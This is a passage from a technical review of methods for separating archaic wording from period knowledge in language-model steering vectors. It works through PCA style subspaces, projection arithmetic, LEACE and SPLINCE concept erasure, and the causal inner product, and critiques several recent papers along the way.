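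The wording could even reverse a conclusion. When Noël changed the description of ordinary use but not the test description, the correlation between detection score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Each correlation is based on only four Qwen models, but the slopes largely reproduced when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the scoring data.

That scoring data also contains surface cues. A classifier that only counts words separated its test prompts from its real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" and "write". Word counts would presumably separate Old English from modern English at least as easily, so a high detection score for an era vector would be little evidence that the vector captures knowledge.

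For the Era Charters, this suggests writing several charters for each era as well as setting more tasks. If different wordings agreed at 0.37 and were otherwise independent, two separate averages of nine wordings would agree at about 0.84. But averaging removes only what differs between the wordings, so a "thou" that every charter elicits would remain.

### Replacing facts with placeholders

One way to get a vector for style alone is to remove the facts from the contrast data. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, did this for customer-support replies in an empathetic or a formal style. They wrote the contrast pairs with placeholders for details such as the customer's name, the order number and the product, so that these details couldn't end up in the style vector. When the steered model answers a real message, the system masks the message's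 details in the same way and restores them afterwards.

Computing the vector from masked text is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that this gives a cleaner vector. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the full system with steering alone, using the same placeholder-based vector in both, and did not compute one from unmasked text. On the empathetic replies, the full system recovered an average of 0.56% of the recorded details, and steering alone recovered none. The figure was low mainly because the steered models usually left the placeholders out of their replies.

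The recorded details included the customer's sentiment, which the system never recovered in the empathetic replies. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the sentiment was entangled with the style. Historical texts would have this problem throughout. A placeholder can replace "Galen" or "London", but the belief that an illness comes from an excess of blood may run through a whole paragraph. Masking names would make a style vector less dependent on particular people and places, but would leave much of the period's reasoning in it.

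### The four cells for a historical era

An era study would need to cross knowledge with wording. Here are four invented answers to a question about treating a fever:

| | Period wording | Modern wording |
|---|---|---|
| Period knowledge | "Thy fever cometh of too much blood; thou must be bled." | "You have a fever because you have too much blood. You need to be bled." |
| Modern knowledge | "Thy fever cometh of bacteria; thou must take an antibiotic." | "You have a fever because of bacteria. You need an antibiotic." |

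Subtracting the lower row's average from the upper row's would give a vector for period knowledge in which archaic words such as "thou" and "cometh" cancel out. The Era Charters of An and colleagues provide only the upper-left and lower-right cells, where knowledge and wording change together.

Those two cells are easy to fill from archives and the internet. Period knowledge in modern wording takes more work, but examples include translations, modernised editions and Levchenko's rewordings of seventeenth-century Italian sentences. The translator has to avoid updating the ideas along with the language, for example by turning "phlogiston" into "oxygen".

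The hardest cell to fill is modern knowledge in period wording. Few people write about antibiotics in the English of 1600, and "antibiotic" is a modern word. A paraphrase such as "a physick that slayeth creatures too small to be seen" avoids the word but is longer and vaguer. Chinese offers better material, because educated writers used Classical Chinese into the twentieth century. Yan Fu's 1898 version of Thomas Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics*, for instance, presents Darwinian ideas in classical prose. Old English has no comparable texts. Language models could write them, but they would probably exaggerate the style, as Underwood and colleagues found for nineteenth-century style.

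Filling each cell from whatever source is available would repeat the weakness in Devbunova's data. It would be safer to have the same writers answer the same questions in all four ways, and then test the vector on topics and writers not used to build it. To separate wording from knowledge, the writers would also first need a rule for classifying phrases such as "by God's grace", which could be a habit of speech or a belief about why people recover.

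## Finding the directions that carry style

An and colleagues looked for style in a second set of texts, which covers everyday topics, such as the passage of time, in Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern versions. The four versions of each topic should have the same meaning, so the differences between their activations should come from register alone.

### From sentences to a subspace

For each pair $i$ of an older and a modern version, the method subtracts one average activation from the other:

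$$d_i = \bar{a}(\text{older}_i) - \bar{a}(\text{modern}_i)$$

PCA then looks for the direction $u$, of length 1, along which these differences are largest overall:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i (u \cdot d_i)^2$$

The top few directions found this way form the style subspace, which An and colleagues later remove from the era vector. They treat this subspace as the dominant linear part of the register and acknowledge that style and meaning also interact non-linearly.

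They do not report how many directions they keep. Keeping too few leaves some style in the era vector, while keeping too many lets other differences between the sentences into the subspace. It is also unclear whether they computed a difference for every pair of sentences or averaged each register first. Averaging first would leave only three differences (Old, Middle and Early Modern, each minus Modern), and so at most three directions.

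Another unreported choice, whether to subtract the average difference before finding the directions, could change the result completely. Standard PCA does subtract it, but here the average difference is what the older versions have in common. In a toy model with two numbers, one for archaic wording and one for talk of war, suppose three pairs have the differences (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1). The formula above picks out archaic wording, since every older version is 5 points more archaic. Subtracting the average difference, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), so the top direction becomes war, and removing it would leave all the archaic wording in place. Real data would be less extreme, because some sentences are more archaic than others, but the style that the older versions share would still be the part most likely to be missed.

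### Do the four versions mean the same?

The published samples cover four topics in each language. The Chinese lines on "wine and gathering" are the clearest failure. In paraphrase, they run:

| Version | What the lines describe |
|---|---|
| Old | Guests listen to zithers and pipes; deer call and graze |
| Middle | Soldiers drink grape wine before battle; few men ever return from war |
| Early Modern | A traveller drinks one more cup before a frontier pass, beyond which he has no friends; drink today and leave tomorrow's worries for tomorrow |
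| Modern | A cup of wine brings joy; friends gather and laugh |

These are different poems. The Old lines come from the *Book of Songs* and don't mention wine, and the Middle lines are a famous Tang poem by Wang Han. The Early Modern entry joins an eighth-century couplet by Wang Wei to a ninth-century one by Luo Yin. Both dates fall in the Middle period, so this entry belongs in the row above.

One bad set of lines would do little harm in a large dataset, because PCA picks out differences that many pairs share, and few other topics would involve soldiers. An and colleagues don't report how many topics there are. A more persistent problem is that three of the four Old Chinese samples quote a classic, while the modern ones are plain sentences. For the passage of time, the Old Chinese sample is Confucius's remark in the *Analects* that time flows on day and night, like a river. A model trained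 on many copies of the *Analects* can probably identify the line. The style subspace could then include a direction for quotations from the classics, or even for Confucius. Removing the subspace could remove some of the knowledge that An and colleagues later test, since Confucius is a correct answer to their question about philosophers.

The English samples keep the meaning much more stable. In all four versions of the sentence about time, it waits for nobody. But the samples read like modern imitations, with lines such as "Wine brings Joy to ev'ry Heart", so they may represent a caricature of the period's language. They also differ in length. The modern sentence about flowers has four words, while the Early Modern one has 13 and adds a sweet perfume. Quotations from the period would have authentic style, but they wouldn't share a meaning. Translations by specialists, checked in both directions,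 would probably be better than either quotations or newly written sentences.

### Two unrelated vectors for the same style

Even perfect pairs would give only one estimate of the style, and another method may find different directions that work as well. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, used two methods to obtain vectors that steered a small Qwen model to write scientific abstracts in a particular author's style.

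The manual method took three of the author's abstracts and had the unsteered model write its own abstract for each of the same papers. Subtracting the model's activations from the author's gave the vector, with the topic held fixed. The learned method trained a separate network to predict a vector from the three abstracts, rewarding it when the steered model assigned a high likelihood to the author's real text. To score the results, a classifier guessed the author of each new abstract:

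| | Authors in the training data (203) | New authors (328) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Manual vector | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Learned vector | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Author's real abstracts | 53.2% | 41.5% |

The two kinds of vector had similar scores but pointed in unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarities at layers 18, 19 and 20 were −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would also have a similarity close to 0. Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support the same style. They add that one direction may still be special, and that their result shows only that steering doesn't require finding it. As a next step, they suggest comparing vectors from separate sets of texts by the same author with vectors from different authors.

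The evidence is weaker than the cosines suggest. On the 203 familiar authors, the manual vectors produced seven more correct attributions than no steering, and the learned vectors produced eight more. The classifier also uses content, which is why it recognises 31% of authors from abstracts written with no attempt at their style. The learned vectors might therefore have gained part of their score by making the model favour an author's preferred terms, and the manual vectors by changing its phrasing. If so, we would expect the two kinds of vector to be unrelated. Popp and colleagues also did not control for a general shift from machine-like to human-like writing, which could raise the score without matching any particular author's style.

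Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested formality, which is closer to a historical register. They computed two directions for formality from the same 50 prompt pairs, one using the difference of means and the other using the top PCA direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.14 in a Qwen model and 0.20 in a Llama model, but steering with either one produced texts with similar formality scores, differing by 0.14 and 0.23 standard deviations.

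This comparison needs an unsteered baseline, because two vectors that barely affected formality would also produce similar formality scores. Similar formality also doesn't mean similar text. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added an unrelated direction to Qwen's formality vector, the model's scores for the next token moved by 40.9 units, almost as much as the formality vector itself had moved them (43.7).

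Their theoretical argument is stronger. The later layers of a model ignore some directions, at least for small steps, so one can add such a direction to a steering vector without changing the output. This is harmless when adding a vector, but it matters when removing one. Let $s$ be the direction that really produces archaic wording, and let $n$ be an ignored direction of the same length at right angles to it. The vectors $s$ and $s + n$ steer equally well. But if an era vector contains $s$ and we remove only its part along $s + n$, then

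$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}(s+n) = \tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}n,$$

so half of the archaic wording survives. If the era vector instead produces style through a direction at right angles to the estimate, as the two vectors of Popp and colleagues might, all of that part survives. A style estimate can therefore be very good at adding style and poor at removing it.

An and colleagues' subspace has an advantage over a single vector if it includes several directions, but all of them come from the same sentences and the same method. Pooling estimates from several methods would capture more of the style, but it would also add the accidental content of every dataset, which would raise the risk of removing knowledge.

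### Searching without matched sentences

Matched sentences are hard to write, so Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, look for style directions using only a prompt. They had a model answer it 30 times, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and averaged the activations over each answer. PCA on these 30 averages gave the directions along which the answers varied most. They kept the top two, steered the model both ways along each, and had another language model name the difference in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

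As a check on the results, eight people said what style controls they would like for 20 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched a request, by a fairly loose measure of word similarity. PCA on embeddings of the answers' text, without the model's activations, reached 38.4% and mostly found differences in length and vocabulary.

The method's results depend heavily on the model. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat the figure fell to 35.3%, because the top directions mainly reflected formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the style may lie in lower directions, which they did not examine. They also did not control for length or bullet points in the other models. The labels can hide such problems, because the labelling model had to name a stylistic difference and never the subject matter. A direction that separated answers about dogs from answers about cats would still get a stylistic name.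 People rated most labels as accurate, but a direction may also carry differences that its label doesn't mention.

Historical style is difficult mainly because a modern model answering a modern prompt almost never writes "thou". Archaic wording can't show up as a direction of variation if none of the 30 answers contain it. It also can't show up if researchers sample answers under an Era Charter and every answer contains "thou". They would need a mixture of modern and archaic answers, and would then have to match the content of the two kinds again.

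*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steering Vector Dissection, a method that works with two unmatched collections. For each token's activation in the target collection, it finds the most similar activation in a batch from the other collection and takes the difference. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so pairing similar tokens should cancel much of what they share and leave the difference in context. This produces many small steering vectors instead of one average.

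A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild each small vector from about four of 16 directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't subtract the average first, which avoids the problem in the toy example above. To find out what each direction does, they steer a model with it and have a language model describe the change.

They tried this on answers to medical research questions, with general instructions and answers as the other collection. The ordinary difference of means was a mixture that could push a model towards immune signalling, mouse experiments or scientific studies, depending on the prompt. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the method separated out four directions:

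- cell signalling and gene regulation
- the jargon of treatments and procedures
- presenting a topic in terms of studies and findings
- diseases and their complications

This result is promising for separating register from subject, because talk of studies and findings is close to a register, while diseases are a subject. But a treatment's jargon and knowledge of the treatment still share a direction. In a Llama model, one direction amounted to frequent use of the word "patients".

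The new directions had more consistent effects than the difference of means. Hiramatsu and colleagues named the main change in each of 128 steered answers and measured how similar the names were. For the medical text, the average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46 for the new directions and 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of means. Part of this gain comes from a filter that keeps only directions with clear, consistent effects. A simpler method, singular value decomposition (essentially PCA without subtracting the average), did better than the autoencoder in three of the four medical comparisons, although some of its directions concerned climate change or neural networks. So An and colleagues' PCA isn't necessarily worse than a more elaborate method.

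The filter would be a serious problem for an era study because it removes directions that are hard to interpret, and Hiramatsu and colleagues note that some of these may represent subtle changes of style or tone. The method also needs far more text than a set of matched sentences (they sampled 8,192 prompts and answers from each collection). It relies on language models to interpret, score and select the directions, with no human labels to check them against. Finally, the nearest modern match for an Old English token may not have the same meaning.

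### Heads that shape a persona

Researchers can look for the parts of the model that write style into the running sum of activations, instead of looking for directions in the sum itself. Each attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that produce personas. They computed difference-of-means vectors for six traits, including humorous, passionate and evil, from answers under contrasting system prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona vector changed direction sharply after the attention step of layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same thing happened at layer 14.

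They then measured how much each head contributed. If $h_i$ is head $i$'s part of the persona vector at that attention step, its score is

$$s_i = h_i \cdot \sum_j h_j.$$

The scores add up to the squared length of the whole vector, so a head with a high score supplies much of the vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering through these heads usually changed the persona with less damage to coherence than steering the whole activation.

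In Qwen, they also set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero while the prompt asked for a persona. Doing this in layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn sharply weakened the persona, while removing random heads did not. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable. This is some of the best evidence that a model's way of speaking can be removed without removing its knowledge. However, MMLU tests whether the model can still answer modern questions, not whether it stays within the limits of a historical period.

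The name "style" is also imprecise, because some of the six traits involve content. One is inventing facts, and evil answers differ from ordinary ones in what they recommend as well as how they sound. Similarly, the same heads might contribute both a historical persona's use of "thou" and its lack of telephones, in which case removing their output would remove both. Izawa and colleagues did not test historical registers, but researchers could compute these scores directly for the era vectors of Llama-3.1-8B.

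The method needs full access to the model's internals and contrasting prompts that bring out the style. It can miss style that many components produce together. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, the heads were spread over several attention layers. An and colleagues' main model has 14 billion parameters, so three heads in one layer may not be enough for it either.

### How many directions to keep

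The number of directions varies greatly between these methods. Mallavarapu and Gu always keep two, which simplifies the labelling but can miss the style altogether, as it may have done in DeepSeek. Three heads in Llama-3.1-8B can write to as many as 384 directions out of 4,096, and some of these may have nothing to do with style.

Hiramatsu and colleagues varied the number of available directions on a second dataset, of safe and unsafe answers. With 16, 32, 64 and 128 directions, 7, 8, 18 and 33 passed their filter, and the concepts generally became finer. They treat the number as a way to set the level of detail, which depends on the purpose. With singular value decomposition, 7, 8, 7 and 11 directions passed, with no clear gain in detail.

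For an era study, the purpose suggests a test. Researchers could estimate the subspace from some of the style pairs and measure how much of the difference in the remaining pairs falls inside it:

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert U_k U_k^{\top} d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

$U_k$ holds the top $k$ directions as columns, and the sums run over the pairs left out of the estimate. In the Qwen model with 5,120 dimensions, ten random directions would capture a share of about 0.2% on average, so a useful style direction should add much more than a random one. The researchers would add directions until the share stopped rising noticeably.

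They should also compute the share for pairs with the same wording but different knowledge, such as two modern English sentences that attribute a fever to "too much blood" and to "bacteria". A good style subspace would have a high share for the style pairs and a low one for these. If both shares rose with every added direction, no choice of $k$ would separate style from knowledge in that dataset, and the researchers would need better sentences.

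## Removing the style directions from the vector

Once An and colleagues had a style subspace, removing it from the era vector took one line of algebra. If the columns of $U$ are the style directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the residual vector is

$$v_{\text{res}} = v - U U^{\top} v.$$

The product $U^{\top}v$ measures how far the era vector $v$ extends along each style direction. Multiplying by $U$ gives the projection of $v$ onto the style subspace, and subtracting this projection from $v$ leaves a vector at right angles to every style direction. An and colleagues call the result the "cognitive vector". The name is too specific, because the vector also contains any component of genre, topic or missed style that lies outside the subspace.

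### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Style points along $s = (1, 0)$ and period knowledge along $k = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart. An era vector with four units of style and two of knowledge is

$$v = 4s + 2k = (4, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (5.2, 1.6).$$

Projecting out $s$ sets the first number to zero and leaves $(0, 1.6)$. The knowledge part was $(1.2, 1.6)$, with a length of 2, so it keeps 80% of its length and turns by about 37 degrees. The projection subtracted 5.2 units along $s$, of which 4 came from style and 1.2 came from the knowledge part, which points partly along $s$.

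Researchers cannot detect this loss from the residual vector alone. The same era vector could consist of 5.2 units of style and 1.6 units of knowledge at right angles to the style, in which case the projection would remove no knowledge. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a separate estimate of the knowledge direction, for example from sentences with the same wording but different knowledge.

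### How overlap limits what survives

If style and knowledge have a cosine similarity of $r$, projecting out style leaves a share of

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

of the knowledge part's length. The loss is small at first and then grows quickly:

| Overlap $r$ | Share of the length that survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 0% |

With several style directions, $r^2$ is the sum of the squared overlaps. Ten directions that each overlap with knowledge by 0.2 give $r^2 = 0.4$ and leave 77%, while twenty leave 45%. A large style subspace can therefore remove a lot of knowledge even if each direction in it overlaps with knowledge only slightly.

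In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied the extreme case in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance (AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.499) but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

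They also let the network choose its own directions. When the two features occurred independently, they ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. At the setting that most reduced how often the features occurred together, the figure was 116 of 240. (This setting also changed how often each feature occurred at all, so co-occurrence may not be the only cause.)

Archaic wording and modern knowledge rarely occur together. If a language model saves space by representing such features as opposing directions, its direction for "thou" may point away from antibiotics and telephones. Removing that direction from the steering vector would then weaken the restriction to what people knew in the period, along with the old wording. This is speculative, since a model with 5,120 dimensions has less need to save space than a network with four. But it is a reason to expect more overlap between style and knowledge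 than between two unrelated concepts.

### A larger dose after rescaling

An and colleagues' steering rule divides each vector by its length, so the step is the same size however short the vector is. In the example, the era vector has a length of 5.44 and becomes $(0.96, 0.29)$, so the part of the step at right angles to style is 0.29. The residual vector $(0, 1.6)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Removing the style direction therefore makes the non-style part of the step 3.4 times as large.

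With a step of length 20, the era vector moves the activation by 19.1 along the style direction and 5.9 at right angles to it, while the residual vector moves it by 20 at right angles. If the residual vector produced fewer anachronisms, the reason could be that the style component had been interfering, or that the residual vector moved the activation further in the non-style directions.

An and colleagues describe steering with the residual vector as "a robust lower bound" on how far the limits of the period persist without style. But rescaling after the projection strengthens whatever is left, so the residual vector could have a larger effect than the same component had inside the era vector. The description would be reasonable if the projection only removed components.

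The size of the problem depends on how much of the vector was style. Rescaling multiplies the residual by only 1.05 if style accounts for 10% of the era vector's squared length, but by 3.2 if it accounts for 90%. The residual is also shorter in the second case, so a larger share of it may be estimation error, which rescaling multiplies too. Researchers can check this by reporting the residual's length as a fraction of the original vector's length.

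They could also divide the residual by the length of the original vector:

$$a \leftarrow a + \lambda \lVert a \rVert \frac{v_{\text{res}}}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This keeps the non-style part of the step at 5.9 in both conditions. The opposite risk is that such a small push might fail only because of its size. The best comparison would test both vectors at many strengths and compare them at equal non-style doses and at equal fluency. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the best one for each method, which at least prevents one method from winning because a fixed strength happened to suit it.

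### Keeping the knowledge direction in place

An orthogonal projection removes everything that lies along the style direction, whatever its source. An oblique projection can delete style while leaving another chosen direction exactly as it was. In the example, the matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends $s$ to zero and leaves $k$ unchanged. Applied to the era vector, it gives $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is the complete knowledge part.

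The price is amplification. The same matrix turns $(0, 1)$ into $(0.75, 1)$, which is 1.25 times as long, so an estimation error in that direction grows by a quarter. Samanta and colleagues show that any linear map that deletes one direction and preserves the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

That is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At complete overlap, no such map exists.

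Accepting some damage to the knowledge direction reduces the amplification, but the reduction is limited. Their bound implies that, at an overlap of 0.9, a map that removes all the style without stretching any vector must move the tip of the unit-length knowledge vector by at least 0.56. If the map is allowed to double the length of some vectors, the minimum falls to 0.13.

This kind of oblique projection also requires the knowledge direction as an input, and anyone with a reliable direction for period knowledge could steer with it and ignore the era vector. The projection is more useful when researchers have a direction for only part of that knowledge. They might estimate a direction for period medicine from matched sentences, preserve it while removing style, and then check whether the remaining vector also limits the model to period knowledge on other subjects, such as travel or astronomy.

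### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), derive an oblique projection from labelled data without needing to be given the direction to protect. The method relies on the fact that no linear classifier can detect a label in a set of activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label. Making the average activations for archaic and modern sentences equal is therefore enough to hide from linear classifiers which kind a sentence is.

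Many maps do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. For two labels, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(a) = a - \frac{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta.$$

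LEACE and orthogonal projection both subtract a multiple of $\Delta$ from each activation, but only LEACE's formula includes $\Sigma^{-1}$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ helps separate the part of an activation that is associated with the label from the part that only points in a similar direction.

The two-dimensional example shows why this could help. Suppose that style and knowledge vary independently and equally in the data, and that the label depends only on style. LEACE then uses the matrix $P$ above, which turns the era vector into $(1.2, 1.6)$ and keeps all of the knowledge. LEACE gets the information it needs from the covariance, so the user does not have to specify $k$.

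This would not work with ordinary historical texts. Suppose instead that old texts differ from modern ones by two units of style for every unit of knowledge, as the era vector does. The $\Delta$ for the label "old" then points the same way as the era vector, and LEACE removes the whole vector. The method needs sentences in which wording and knowledge vary separately. It also needs a good estimate of the covariance, which has about 13 million distinct entries for activations of 5,120 numbers. Belrose and colleagues fitted their language-model erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, far more text than most sets of matched sentences contain.

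Their main experiment on language models shows how much the choice of projection matters. They removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer and measured how badly the models then predicted text, in bits per byte. The results for LLaMA 7B were:

| Removed from every layer | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| The same number of random directions | 0.69 |
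| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.24 |

SAL, an older method, removes the directions that vary with the label but doesn't correct for correlations between features. Belrose and colleagues conclude that with SAL alone, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. An and colleagues' projection doesn't correct for such correlations either. If period knowledge weakened after the projection, some of the loss could come from damage to other features, so we couldn't attribute all of it to the missing style.

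LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear one without damaging the activations. LEACE also can't preserve a feature that shares its direction completely with the label. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment with opposite features, it left an error of 0.044 for feature A, barely lower than the 0.046 from removing B's direction.

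### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the overall change small, but a small change can still fall on the information that matters most. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), uses two labels, a concept $z$ to remove and a task $y$ to preserve:

$$P\,\Sigma_{az} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{ay} = \Sigma_{ay}$$

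Here $\Sigma_{az}$ and $\Sigma_{ay}$ are the covariances of the activations with the two labels. The first condition makes the concept undetectable to any linear classifier, as in LEACE. The second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. Of the maps that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. One application removes gender from short biographies while preserving the person's profession, which is difficult because many professions are mostly male or mostly female.

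For an era study, $z$ could record whether a sentence's wording is archaic, and $y$ whether the sentence attributes a fever to too much blood or to bacteria. SPLINCE works only if the activations' covariances with $z$ and $y$ point in different directions after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In period texts, archaic wording and period medicine would almost always occur together, so the two labels would be nearly the same and the two directions would be identical or close to it. If the directions are at right angles after whitening, LEACE already preserves the task and SPLINCE gives the same result.

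Holstege and colleagues also prove that the second condition makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the classifier adjusts its weights to compensate. The condition does matter when the later parts of the model stay frozen, as they do in steering. So even if a newly trained classifier can still find period knowledge in the edited activations, the frozen model may not be able to use it.

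### Editing the vector or the activations

Belrose and colleagues and Holstege and colleagues edit activations, whereas An and colleagues edit only the vector that they add. For any map of the form $r(a) = Pa + b$, the relation between the two is

$$r(a + v) = r(a) + Pv.$$

Let $a$ be the activation, $v$ the steering vector, and $P$ the operation that removes the style directions. Removing style from the steered activation gives $P(a + v)$. Removing it only from the vector gives $a + Pv$, which still contains whatever style the prompt and the earlier text put into $a$.

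Editing the vector tests whether the rest of it is enough to keep the model within a historical period. Later layers can still produce words like "thou", since old subjects tend to come with old words. Erasing style from the activations tests whether the model can keep to the period when a layer carries no linear trace of archaic wording. This test is more demanding, and the erasure may damage ordinary writing, because the model also needs these directions to write in a modern style. Later layers may also rebuild the style, which is why Belrose and colleagues erase their concept from one layer after another, fitting each map to activations already edited at the earlier layers.

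LEACE's guarantee concerns how well a classifier can sort a set of labelled activations, so it doesn't carry over to a single vector. One can still apply the matrix to an era vector, as in the example above, but the result needs its own test.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe a related confusion in a well-known study of refusal. The researchers added a vector to make a model refuse requests, projected out the same direction to stop it refusing, and treated both results as evidence for one refusal direction. But a vector's length matters only when it is added, not when it is projected out. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object to treating them as tests of the same thing. In an era study, the best direction for adding archaic style may therefore not be the best one to remove.

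Plain modern output is also weak evidence that the style has gone. Samanta and colleagues trained their network to stop outputting feature B while keeping the compression step fixed. The AUROC for B fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, brought it back to 0.815, so the network still contained the information about B. An era vector could similarly make archaic wording more likely, but not enough for an old word to appear.

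### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

Even a perfect projection makes the steering vector perpendicular to the style directions only at the layer where the researcher adds it. Later layers are not linear, so two perpendicular pushes can still affect each other there. Suppose a unit in a later layer adds the two numbers in an activation, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0. A push of $(0.6, 0)$ or $(0, 0.6)$ alone has no effect, but together they produce an output of 0.2. Removing the first push would also remove an effect that the second helped produce. Many models also rescale each activation to a standard size before each step, so a large push in one direction shrinks the activation's components in other directions.

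Right angles can mislead even if the later layers are linear. The residual vector in the worked example equals

$$(0, 1.6) = 2k - 1.2s.$$

Suppose that a later layer measures style with the weights $(1, -0.75)$. These give 1 for the style direction and 0 for the knowledge direction, so they detect style. They give −1.2 for the residual vector, so it pushes the model away from archaic wording. The same kind of detector for knowledge, with weights $(0, 1.25)$, gives 2, so no knowledge is lost. With other style weights, such as $(1, 0)$, the residual is neutral. A projection's effect on the model's behaviour depends on how the model reads the activation, so we can't determine it from the angle alone.

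Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why training doesn't fix these angles. A model chooses its next word by comparing its final activation $h$ with a vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$:

$$P(y) \propto \exp\big(h^{\top} g(y)\big)$$

If we triple the second number in every word vector and divide the second number in every final activation by three, every probability stays the same. But the perpendicular word directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, which are about 143 degrees apart. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor either set of angles.

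Park and colleagues therefore propose a different measure of angle, the causal inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product has the form

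$$\langle u, w \rangle_C = u^{\top} M w$$

and equals zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. As *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) sets out, the usual choice for $M$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the model's word vectors.

When a concept has a representation in Park and colleagues' sense, adding it to the final activation changes the probability of that concept without changing the probability of any separable concept. An era study needs this property but may not meet the conditions for it. The theory covers the final activation, while steering is usually applied earlier. It also covers only concepts that show up in a single word, such as the choice between "thou" and "you", and not a belief about blood that is expressed over a paragraph. Finally, the estimate of $M$ assumes that knowing the value of one separable concept for a random word gives little information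 about the value of another. That seems doubtful here, because an archaic word is very unlikely to name a modern invention.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the whitening behind the causal inner product makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. Joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites, came out close to perpendicular, as did categories made of random objects. The same pattern appeared with word vectors from an untrained model. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02. Finding that style and knowledge are perpendicular under the causal inner product would therefore be little evidence that a model represents them separately.

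No choice of inner product can make all concepts perpendicular if there are more concepts than dimensions, and researchers generally think there are far more. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) concludes that only nearly right angles are possible. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects steering. For each text, they consider the line from its current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector usually points partly off this line. The size of the off-line part is predictable, but whether it helps or hinders the change depends on the text. Projecting style out of an era vector also changes this part, so it may strengthen the vector's effect on one prompt and weaken it on another. An average over prompts could hide both changes.

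It seems safer to measure independence by intervening than to infer it from an angle. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, erase one concept with LEACE and check how much harder it becomes to recover another:

$$\text{interference} = 1 - \frac{\text{recoverability of } B \text{ after erasing } A}{\text{recoverability of } B \text{ before}}$$

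If erasing archaic wording lowered a classifier's score for period knowledge from 0.5 to 0.3, the interference would be 0.4. Pont and Garth also trained transformations that separate overlapping concepts before erasing one of them, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average. For steering, the result would still have to be in a form that the frozen later layers can use. Their interference score measures whether a classifier can recover the knowledge, so researchers would still need to test what the model writes.

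### The planted topic

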